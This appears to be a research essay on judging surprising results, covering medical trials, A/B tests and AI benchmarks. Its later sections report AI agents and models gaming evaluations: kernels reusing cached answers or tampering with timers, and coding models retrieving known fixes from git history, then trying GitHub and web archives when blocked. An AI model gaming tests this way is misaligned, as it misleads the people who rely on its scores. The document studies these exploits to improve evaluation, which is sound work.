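Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, searched the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, whose reviews pool the trials of each treatment, for trials with a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. The database contained 85,002 topics, each of which compares treatments on one outcome, such as pain relief after surgery. The odds of an outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. If one patient in six recovers without a treatment, the odds are 1 to 5. If half recover with it, the odds are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 5.

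In 9.7% of topics the first published trial had an effect this large, and in another 6.1% only a later trial did. Pooling these trials with others on the same topic made the effect smaller in 90% of the first group and 98% of the second. The median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20 in the first group and from 10.02 to 2.60 in the second. In a random sample of 250 topics from each group, the pooled effect was still very large and had a p-value below 0.001 in 46 of the 500 topics (9.2%). A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the treatment made no difference.

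The other 454 effects were not all false. If one patient in six recovers without treatment, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 70% recover with it, and an odds ratio of 4.20 means that 46% do. A treatment with the smaller effect is still well worth having. Williams wrote in *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong*, an article from Stanford's medical school, that the very large effect "disappeared" in more than 90% of cases, which is easy to misread as no effect at all. The analysis did not examine whether the trials' methods were flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability*, so it can't show how many of the effects came from errors.

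Some of the largest claimed results did not hold up when they were tested again. One example from the same newspaper article is the cancer drug Avastin. Early trials suggested it might double the time breast cancer patients lived without their disease getting worse. Later studies found no improvement, and in 2011 the American regulator withdrew its approval for that use.

The count also omits some of the largest real effects. Ioannidis pointed out that doctors never run randomised trials of some treatments that probably work extremely well, such as resuscitating a person who has collapsed, because nobody would withhold them. Among the treatments that did go through trials, he and his colleagues found only one with a large, well-supported effect on deaths, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing.

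In 2016 another team used the same database to compare very large effects with the results of later large trials, which had to include at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. Only 44 topics met all the team's conditions. The large trial found a weaker effect in 43 of them. It still found a significant effect in the same direction in 25 topics, but not in the other 19, or 43%. Those 19 are the closest thing in medicine to a count of false large effects, although some could be real but small effects that even a large trial missed.

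Large trials confirmed the direction of the original effect far more often when the original evidence was strong. Where the first trial had a p-value below 0.001, the large trial did so in 19 of 21 cases. By subtraction, it did so in only 6 of the other 23. All 44 original effects were very large, so a reader could not have told from size alone which ones to believe. However, the sample is small, and trials that attract a large follow-up may not be typical.

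Many large effects never get a proper check. *Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* (Frost, Baskin and Wampold, 2020) examined 137 trials comparing therapies for depression and anxiety. In 12 of them, one therapy beat another by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Other papers had cited these 12 trials 1,035 times, but nobody had repeated any of them with the same methods. Four later trials were loosely similar, and two of those partly agreed with the original results. In one of the two, the difference between therapies was 0.55 standard deviations, down from 1.27 in the original trial.

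Small trials also exaggerate effects when they weren't chosen for striking results, but much less. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compares small and large trials of the same treatments. On average, a treatment that had no effect in large trials would have seemed to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 15% in small ones. For small trials published before the first large one, the figure was 19%.

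### Why small tests exaggerate real effects

An estimate can shrink without anyone making a mistake, because tests as small as the rounded-button study exaggerate any small effect they detect. *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (Kohavi, 2023) gives an example from another website. An A/B test shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors. In this example, about 22,000 people see each version, and 0.91% of those who see the old one click a certain button. Suppose new wording truly raises that rate by 5%.

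Each group produces only about 200 clicks, so chance typically moves the measured gain up or down by about 10 percentage points. The measured gain must reach about 19% to be statistically significant. A true gain of 5% produces a significant result only about 7% of the time, and Kohavi calculates that the measured gain in those cases averages 23%, or 4.6 times the true gain. Reliably detecting a 5% gain would take about 688,000 visitors for each version.

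Anyone who repeated the experiment on that scale would probably find a gain of about 5% instead of 23%. The original claim would have been badly exaggerated, but the new wording would still be better.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. According to a review that Kohavi and colleagues cite, the median power in neuroscience is only about 21%, and first estimates are typically 25% to 50% too high. They also cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects that were, on average, half the size of the originals. The project did not select studies for unusually large effects, so some of the shrinkage in medicine would probably have happened to ordinary results as well.

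Low power also makes it more likely that a significant result is entirely false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. At 80% power, it detects 80 of the 100. About 2.5% of the 900 that don't work, or 22 or 23 ideas, will also look like significant improvements by luck, so about 22% of the apparent successes are false. At 20% power, the company detects only 20 of the 100 and still gets the same 22 or 23 false ones, so more than half of its apparent successes are false. One in ten is a realistic success rate. Kohavi and colleagues give rates of 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at Bing and 8% for Airbnb's search.

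### Extreme results in online experiments

Kohavi's figure of nine in ten is closer to a rate of false results than the medical counts are, because it refers to results that a specific fault had invalidated. He recalls that he often invoked Twyman's law when colleagues presented extreme results, and that they found such a fault "probably 9 out of 10 times". The figure is an expert's estimate from memory. It covers only the results he chose to question, so a larger share of all extreme results may have been sound. Some were, including the Bing advertising experiment, which he says the company replicated several times.

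A test by Optimizely, which sells testing software, illustrates how luck differs from other kinds of error. The company changed a button on its own site from "Get started" to "Watch a demo" and reported a 75% increase in clicks. Kohavi suspects that the increase was mostly luck because the test was too small. But about 22,000 visitors saw each version, so the published click rates of 0.91% and 1.59% correspond to roughly 202 and 352 clicks. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion tests.

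The published p-value of 0.02 does not fit those counts, so at least one of them is probably wrong. If the counts are right, the gain was either real or due to something other than sampling luck, such as a fault in how the software recorded clicks. Kohavi also noticed that Optimizely's site still showed the old wording, which is odd if the company believed its result.

### Counts from AI

AI researchers do not seem to have counted how many announced records later proved false, although they have counted exploits, unfair comparisons and faulty test questions.

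The closest thing to a count of false records comes from contests to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its developers rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions, as exploits. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. Another 3.3% tampered with the timing functions to produce falsely short times. The 14.5% covers both slow and fast submissions, so the share of exploits among apparent records could be much higher.

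Exploits can be rare once a benchmark has good checks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 453 kernels that still beat the standard software after the benchmark's developers corrected the comparison and added hidden tests. Two AI models searched for remaining exploits and agreed on six suspects, of which four, or 0.9% of the total, were real. The drop from 14.5% to 0.9% can't be attributed to the checks, because the two figures come from different benchmarks and the second leaves out every kernel that failed the earlier tests.

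Unfair comparisons may be far more common than exploits. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations for fluids better with machine learning than with a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) had compared the new method with a weak version of the old one. Some of the new methods may still be better, but those papers don't show it.

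In its *leaderboard integrity update*, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, names three agents whose entries it removed or rescored. This confirms that false scores reach public leaderboards but doesn't show how often. Counts of faulty questions can't be used to estimate that rate, because such faults often lower scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing flawed tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks examined, by about 13 percentage points on one.

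### When a bigger claim is less likely to be true

Suppose that a share q of reported gains are real and the rest are errors. Let R(x) be how common gains of size x are among the real ones, and E(x) how common they are among the errors. Real gains of size x then make up q × R(x) of all reports, and errors of that size make up (1 − q) × E(x). The chance that a reported gain of size x is real is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

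chance of being real = q × R(x) ÷ [q × R(x) + (1 − q) × E(x)]

It is easier to see what size does if we write this as odds:

odds of being real = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × [R(x) ÷ E(x)]

The first bracket is the same for every claim, so a claim's size matters only through the second, which compares how often real gains reach that size with how often errors do.

Suppose that the sizes of gains follow a power law, and that the smallest gain we count has size 1. The share of results larger than x is then x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 3, one result in 1,000 is larger than 10, compared with about one in 32 with an exponent of 1.5. The frequency of results near size x is proportional to a × x^(−a−1).

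Now suppose that 80% of reported gains are real, that real gains have a tail exponent of 3, and that errors have one of 1.5. Then:

odds of being real = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (3 × x^(−4)) ÷ (1.5 × x^(−2.5)) = 8 × x^(−1.5)

The table compares this case with two others, in which real gains are still 80% of the total but the tails differ.

| Size of claimed gain | Errors have the heavier tail (real 3, errors 1.5) | Equal tails (both 1.5) | Real gains have the heavier tail (real 1.5, errors 3) |
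|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 98% |

When errors and real gains have equally heavy tails, a claimed gain of size 10 is as credible as one of size 1. In the last column, the largest claims are the most credible. A larger claim is therefore less credible only where errors have the heavier tail.

The second column also shows that the largest claims can be unreliable in a field where most claims are real. Only 11% of claims of size 10 or more would be real, even though 80% of all claims are. The exponents are invented, so it is a coincidence that this is close to Kohavi's one in ten. But the example does show that his estimate is compatible with most ordinary results at Microsoft and Airbnb being sound.

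The larger the share of all claims that are real, the larger a claim has to be before we should doubt it. With the same tails as in the second column, a claim has an even chance of being real at about size 1.6 if half of all claims are real, at size 4 if 80% are, and at about size 11 if 95% are.

### Where errors have the heavier tail

The best measurements of how often very large real gains occur come from online experiments. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) covers about 1,500 experiments at Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. It estimates power-law tail exponents between 0.8 and 1.3 for the true effects on four short-term measures, so a few changes had far larger effects than the rest. Luck is much less likely to produce such extremes, because sampling error follows a normal distribution, whose tail is thinner than any power law's. *Empirical Bayes Estimation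 of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a company whose true effects are distributed this way should heavily discount modest gains, which are often luck, but hardly discount the outliers.

This seems to contradict Kohavi, who found at the same company that most extreme results were invalid. The likely explanation is that Azevedo and colleagues first removed experiments with signs of trouble, such as unequal numbers of users in the two groups. The remaining errors came mostly from luck, which rarely produces an enormous error in a test with 20 million users. Kohavi was questioning results before anyone had removed the faulty ones, and a software bug can produce an error of almost any size. An extreme result that deserves suspicion at first could therefore deserve confidence once it has passed such a check.

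Medicine is one of the fields where a very large claimed effect is a reason for doubt. Most real effects are modest, and many trials are so small that luck alone can produce a huge odds ratio. Half of the first trials with very large effects had 18 or fewer patients with the outcome being measured. But luck was a poor explanation for results with very low p-values, and the direction of those effects usually held up.

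For kernels, the size of a claimed speed-up can be enough to show that it is false. A graphics chip can do only so many calculations a second, which limits any real speed-up but not the one reported by a program that tampers with the clock. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes AI agents that achieved implausibly large speed-ups in several cases, for example by saving the answer from the first run and returning it on later ones. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, found that some exploits in live contests produced physically impossible scores. At physically impossible sizes R(x) is zero, so the claim is false no matter how honest the other entrants are.

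A benchmark scored out of 100 limits the size of both real gains and errors, but an exploit can reach the maximum in one step. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a program built to exploit flaws scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. Real records on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, mostly rose in small steps. Very large leads on poorly protected benchmarks therefore deserve extra suspicion. But the Berkeley test didn't measure how often developers submit such programs, and nobody has measured how large false gains on AI benchmarks usually are.

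Historical technology records look different because their real jumps have a very heavy tail. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more that AI Impacts found, 39 were at least 100 years. A power law with an exponent of about 0.35 would give that proportion. The true exponent may be higher, because some of the 39 probably reflect gaps in the data and a jump measured in years looks larger when earlier progress was slow. Still, nuclear weapons made such a large jump that it would be a mistake to assume real jumps in technology stay close to the ten-year minimum. The size of such a record would count against it only if errors had an even heavier tail.

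A well-run test can change which of these patterns applies, because it removes many of the largest errors but not the real gains. AlphaFold 2's 25-point lead on the hardest proteins would have been much more suspicious if CASP had published the structures in advance.

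## What separated the real jumps from the errors and exploits?

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 kept their gains in tests where the suspected fault could not have raised their scores. Most of the false jumps shrank or vanished under the same conditions. Such tests distinguished real jumps from false ones better than the size of the lead, the availability of the code or any other common sign. Five doubtful results from 2015 to 2026 show how such faults arise and how people find them.

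### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels for graphics chips. The company claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a toolkit in which many researchers write neural networks (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup was much smaller than the claimed range, at 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250.

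The system started by translating a PyTorch operation into a kernel, and an automatic check compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's. Language models then proposed new versions, four at a time, after seeing up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check. A kernel that wrongly passed the check could therefore become an example for the models to copy. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes this problem in another system, where an agent that had found an exploit tended to reuse it in later attempts.

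Some of Sakana's kernels passed the correctness check by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run instead of calculating their own. Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them, and within days a Twitter user had traced the problem to the checking code. Outsiders timed one kernel that Sakana had billed as 150 times faster than PyTorch and found it was three times slower. In a statement reproduced in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and could find other exploits in the tasks. The company apologised and promised a revised paper.

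METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described a very similar fault six days before the date on Sakana's paper. METR's researchers used the same benchmark, KernelBench, but removed 45 of its 250 tasks as flawed and then checked the models' solutions by hand. They threw out one solution that was "way too fast" because they believed it had picked up the correct answer from reused memory. With these precautions, the average speedup was about 2 times. Lange and colleagues knew of METR's filtering but kept every task so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. They relied on their own check of the fastest kernels, but it evidently missed the exploit.

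In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published Sakana's revised work as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the flawed tasks, close to 90 of the 200, the average fell to 1.49 times.

Two of their examples show different ways a task can be flawed. One task multiplies a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each row. The PyTorch version carried out the full multiplication, including all the zeros. The new kernel skipped the zeros and was 51 times faster. It was correct, but a programmer could probably have got most of the gain by rewriting one line of PyTorch. In the other task, a long calculation ends in a step that turns any single number into 1, so the answer never depends on the input.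 A kernel that output the constant without doing the calculation was 124 times faster.

The more modest figures agree fairly well. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the true gain closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That range includes the original medians and the September average, and METR's figure is at its upper end. The original claim was badly wrong about the largest speedups but may have been roughly right for a typical task.

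### Common exploits in KernelBench

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four exploits that the benchmark's developers have often seen:

- The model calls ready-made library functions instead of writing a kernel.
- The model writes a kernel but never uses it, and runs simpler code or a library function in its place.
- The kernel does nothing and returns the answer that the reference program left in memory.
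- The kernel does its work where the timer does not register it, so the measured time is too short.

When a model calls library functions instead of writing its own fast code, its answers are correct and the measured speed is real. The score is misleading only because the model didn't write the fast code, and it is unlikely to look astonishing. Returning an old answer or evading the timer can cut the measured time to almost nothing. Researchers who inspect only the largest speedups will therefore tend to catch those two exploits and miss the borrowed library code.

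The laboratory recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even if it has passed every automatic check. Its developers found that after they patched the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect.

Some tasks gave misleading results without any exploit. Dozens finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measured time and hide the difference between good and bad code. The developers made these tasks much larger, and one that had taken 0.013 milliseconds now takes about 7 milliseconds.

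### Looking up past repairs

Poolside, a company that trains its own coding models, caught a false jump before announcing it. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how a training run of the Laguna M.1 model gained 20% (probably percentage points) on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

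SWE-Bench Pro, like SWE-bench Verified, uses bugs in public software that programmers have since fixed. The model receives the project from before the fix and has to repair the bug. But the files included the project's git history, a log of every change, with the later entries still in it, so the model could find the fix there and copy it. Someone had reported this leak the year before.

Adams and colleagues became suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks, and they easily found the leak once they looked at its attempts. They removed the later entries, but then found that the model had other ways to look up answers. It searched for the original project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and when they blocked GitHub, it tried web archives and sites that distribute finished software. Telling the model not to cheat reduced this behaviour but did not stop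 it.

In some cases it was hard to say whether the model had cheated. For one graphics task on another benchmark, the agent found a similar program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it. Programmers often do this, and Adams and colleagues would not call it cheating outright. They don't report a score for the model when it can't use any of these methods, so it is unclear how much of the 64% was real.

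Cursor, a coding tool company with its own model, Composer 2.5, measured the effect on finished models. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. An AI auditor read each attempt without knowing whether it had passed, and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones.

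Cursor then ran the tests again after removing the project's history and blocking the internet, except for approved sites from which programs install standard components. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Normal score | Score with look-ups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
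| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Like the others, the older Opus 4.6 could have looked up answers on SWE-Bench Pro, but doing so accounted for less than a point of its score.

The audit and the second run seem to disagree. If Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful repairs, those repairs account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet blocking look-ups lowered its score by only 14 points. The model probably often looked up answers it could have worked out. On these figures, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose repairs it retrieved without help. Finding an exploit in a model's record therefore doesn't show how much of its score depended on the exploit.

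The stricter scores are estimates too. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use, so part of the drop may not be due to cheating, and a model may still have memorized some repairs during training. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat. Cursor has an interest in these findings because it promotes its private benchmark as less vulnerable, but its own model had the largest drop it found on SWE-Bench Pro.

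### A customised model and 200 submissions

Llama 4 Maverick came second in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, with a version that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", according to a reader's comment on the blog thezvi. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But visitors were not told that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

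LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the released version to the ranking. That version ranked below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which includes a post from a user who found it in 32nd place.

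A statistical correction had given only a hint of this. When the site adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, The Decoder reported. Presentation therefore explained some of its success. But adjusting one model's votes could not show how visitors would rate a different model. Finding that out required testing the released version.

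Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of his account, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was critical of Meta's AI work in general, but this claim fits what LMArena had found.

Unlike Maverick, which placed second, Baidu reported a record in 2015, although by a small margin. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) gave Baidu's top-5 error on ImageNet as 4.58%. Google had reported 4.82% that March and Microsoft 4.94% a month earlier, according to MIT Technology Review (2015), so Baidu was ahead of Google by 0.24 percentage points. Wu and colleagues stressed a 31% improvement over the winner of the 2014 contest, but the improvement over Google's result was about 5%.

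The organisers kept the answers on a server that scored at most two submissions a week from each team. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May, including more than 40 times in five days, when the limit allowed fewer than 50 over the whole period. The organisers pointed out that a team with that many scores could pick the best of many similar versions and decide which methods to develop further. They told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked it not to enter again for 12 months. The team apologised and added a note to its paper (quoted by VentureBeat).

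Picking the luckiest version probably doesn't explain the whole lead. On 100,000 photographs, chance typically moves an error rate of this size by about 0.07 points. If a team submitted 200 equally good versions whose luck was independent, the lowest error rate would be about 0.18 points too low. Baidu would have gained less, because its versions were tested on the same photographs and were probably much alike. Using the scores to guide development could have increased the gain by an unknown amount. The organisers did not claim that Baidu's system was worse than Google's. The record was invalid, but the system may have been about as good as Baidu said.

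### How the cases compare

The table sets the five doubtful results beside AlexNet and AlphaFold 2. For Sakana it covers only the largest speedups.

| Case | Who held the answers? | Could outsiders rerun it? | Did the gain appear on other tests? | Could anyone isolate its source? | Were there partial precursors? | Did others match it within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (real) | Organisers | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
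| AlphaFold 2 (real) | Laboratories and organisers | Not until July 2021 | Yes, on unsolved proteins | Not at first | Yes | Roughly |
| Sakana | The test program, within the kernels' reach | Yes | No | Yes, reused answers and flawed tasks | Yes, smaller speedups | No |
| Poolside | The test environment, within the model's reach | No, only staff | No | Yes, past repairs | Yes | Yes, a month later |
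| Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | Public websites and project histories | Yes | In part | Yes, look-ups | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nobody, because visitors voted | Only the released version | Unclear | In part, tuning for chat | Yes | Others were already level or ahead |
| Baidu | Organisers, who scored about 200 tries | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Google was already close |

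Whether entrants had access to the answers comes closest to separating the real jumps from the rest. They had none in both real cases, but the answers were within reach for Sakana, Poolside and Opus 4.8. Baidu is the exception, because it never saw the labels but could learn a little about them from each score. Hiding the answers therefore protects a test only if entrants get few attempts. Access to the answers doesn't necessarily make a score false, as Opus 4.6 shows.

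Published code was a poor sign of whether a result was real. Someone who trusted only results with public code would have accepted Sakana's speedups in February 2025 and dismissed AlphaFold 2 in December 2020. Publishing the code still helped in Sakana's case, because it let outsiders expose the fault within days. Before DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method, outsiders could have much confidence in its accuracy only because CASP had tested it blind.

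An identical rerun would have reproduced most of these faults. The useful reruns changed one thing, such as the timing method, access to past repairs or the model version.

### When a gain should appear elsewhere

Poolside's staff first became suspicious because the gain appeared on only one benchmark. But AlexNet also did well at locating objects, and AlphaFold 2 helped laboratories with proteins whose structures were unsolved. After control of the test answers, a gain on a second test is probably the most useful sign that a jump is real. The second test has to measure the same ability without sharing any flaw in the first.

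A jump on two benchmarks is weak evidence of real progress if both expose their answers. Opus 4.8 scored far above Opus 4.6 on both SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, but looking up answers had inflated both scores. Adams and colleagues found past bug fixes in the files of several related benchmarks, so a model could have shown the same false jump on all of them.

The lack of a gain elsewhere also doesn't prove that a jump is false, because some real jumps are narrow. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was probably much further ahead of trend in computer security than in general ability. Someone who expected an equal lead everywhere would have rejected the security result for a bad reason.

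### Known causes, precursors and later matches

In these cases the false gains had the clearest causes, so a clear explanation did not show that a gain was real. When Cursor blocked look-ups, 14 points disappeared, but no single component that the Toronto team removed from AlexNet accounted for more than a fraction of its lead. Real advances often combine several improvements, while an exploit may need only one flaw. The better test is whether the gain came from doing the task better, as with a deeper network, or from finding past repairs in a log.

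Precursors did not separate the real jumps from the errors and exploits, because both groups had them. Convolutional networks could read handwritten digits long before AlexNet, and CASP scores had been rising since 2016. But METR had also measured real speedups from AI-written kernels just before Sakana's announcement, and Google was already close to Baidu's error rate. A precursor makes it more plausible that a method works, but it doesn't show that the method works a hundred times better. Some real jumps also had no precursor, such as nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive.

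Later results are better evidence that a jump was real if other groups reach them with the same method. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 both pass this test, since other groups beat AlexNet within a year and roughly matched AlphaFold 2 within eight months. But nobody has made speedups of 10 to 100 times routine for AI-written kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reports a best average speedup of 2.85 times on 59 tasks after screening for exploits. Databricks, which sells AI services, reports kernels 1.8 to 5.2 times faster than the best available in vLLM, a program for running language models. Its engineers also found flaws in their own measurements, including kernels that looked cheaper because they reused code left over from an earlier attempt.

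On a benchmark where scores are rising quickly, others will soon match even a false score, so a later match doesn't show that the first score was real. Poolside's model reached about 64% on SWE-Bench Pro with the help of past repairs. A month later, Cursor measured 73.0% for Opus 4.8 with look-ups blocked. This did not validate Poolside's score, because a different model had reached that level in a different way. Waiting for a match also doesn't help someone who has to decide now.

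### Real gains inside inflated scores

Some jumps are partly real. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 was 14.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 under normal conditions and 6.0 points ahead with look-ups blocked, so about 40% of the apparent improvement remained. The normal scores greatly overstated the progress between the two models, but anyone who dismissed them because of the cheating would have missed a real gain.

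Models can also keep the same ranking after an exploit is blocked. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Composer 2.5 on SWE-Bench Pro with and without look-ups, and its lead grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points when Cursor blocked them, because Composer had depended on them more. Inflated scores can therefore make the gap between two models look smaller or larger than it is.

Sakana's result was also partly real. Language models could write kernels that were somewhat faster than PyTorch, and they have since become better at it, but Sakana's kernels were not 100 times faster than good code. The announcement would have been much less exciting but more accurate if it had reported the medians first.

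### Size and hindsight

The size of a lead did not separate the real jumps from the errors and exploits. Among the results scored in percentage points, AlphaFold 2 had the largest lead, 25 points on the hardest proteins, and it was real. Baidu had the smallest, 0.24 points, and its record was invalid. But Poolside's gain of about 20 points was not real, although it was larger than AlexNet's real lead of almost 11. A point does not mean the same thing on every benchmark, but no cut-off would have sorted these cases correctly.

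The size of a jump was a more useful warning sign for kernels, where outsiders questioned the most extreme speedups first. Even there, a large speedup was only a reason to check the result. METR did not discard results merely for being large. After it removed flawed tasks and the one result it considered spurious, the largest remaining speedup was 30 times, though it warns that some of the remaining tasks are probably flawed too.

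Seven cases are too few to show how often any of these signs would mislead. A sign that misses 45% of false claims would still flag all five doubtful results about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty is greater for the real jumps because there are only two. A sign that wrongly rejects 78% of real jumps would still accept both about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

These calculations treat the cases as a random sample, which they are not. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are famous because they turned out to be real, and both came from unusually careful contests. The false results are known because somebody exposed them, so their faults were probably easier to find than most. An exploit nobody noticed would still count as a real jump, and a real jump everyone dismissed might not appear in any list. To measure error rates fairly, someone would have to collect surprising claims as they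 appeared, record each sign before the outcome was known, and then check every claim, including those nobody found interesting enough to dispute.

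## What has it cost to dismiss a real jump?

Dismissing or discounting real jumps has cost Microsoft at least $50 million in revenue, deprived several scientists of credit for discoveries, and left AI forecasters badly surprised. Most of the loss came from not running an easy check. Doubt that led to a check did much less harm, although it delayed news of the Antarctic ozone hole by a few months. Two of the four main cases are not strictly dismissals, since Microsoft's managers postponed an untested idea and the forecasters underestimated a score that did not yet exist.

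### Bing's longer headlines

In 2012 an employee working on Bing suggested lengthening its ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Program managers gave the idea low priority, according to a Harvard Business Review article quoted in GoodUI's *Pattern #43*. It went untried for more than six months, among hundreds of other suggestions, until a developer noticed that it would be easy to code and tried it.

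Within hours, revenue was so high that it triggered an automatic alert. Kohavi and colleagues write that such alerts usually mean a serious bug, such as billing advertisers twice. But this time revenue really had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of users' experience had not become significantly worse.

At that rate, a six-month delay cost Microsoft at least $50 million, while the test took one engineer a few days. The comparison is a little unfair, because the managers did not know which of the hundreds of ideas was the valuable one. Testing 500 ideas at three days each would have taken one engineer between six and seven years, or about $3 million if an engineer costs $500,000 a year. That is still far less than the delay cost, though many of the other ideas would surely have taken longer than three days.

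The managers could hardly have predicted the result. Bing now runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and Kohavi and colleagues say that a simple change produces such a large gain only once every few years. Once every three years would be about one experiment in 30,000. The managers were reasonable to expect little, but they seem not to have given enough weight to how easy the idea was to test.

Once the result existed, nobody is known to have dismissed it. The alert raised a doubt, and the company replicated the experiment several times.

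### NASA and the Antarctic ozone hole

Part of the popular story about NASA and the ozone hole is wrong, according to a post on RealClimate, a climate science blog. In that story, NASA's software threw away satellite readings of the hole because they were too low to be believed, and the agency found them only after British scientists published their own measurements in 1985. The blogger had often told the story this way before discovering the error.

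The software flagged the readings but did not delete them. It estimated the ozone above a place by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. The total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure). Estimates far outside that range were unreliable, so the software marked anything below 180 as doubtful.

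Bhartia and McPeters worked on the satellite data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), they say that the team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey writes to NASA's Wallops centre about readings of around 200 units at Halley Bay, and asks whether satellites can confirm them |
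| November 1983 | Wallops replies that it has forwarded the letter to a colleague there |
| June 1984 | Goddard processes the satellite data for October 1983 and finds very low values |
| October 1984 | New readings from the South Pole agree with the satellite |
| December 1984 | Goddard's team submits an abstract for a conference in Prague |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin publish the Halley Bay measurements in *Nature* |
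| August 1985 | Goddard's team shows its map of the ozone hole in Prague |

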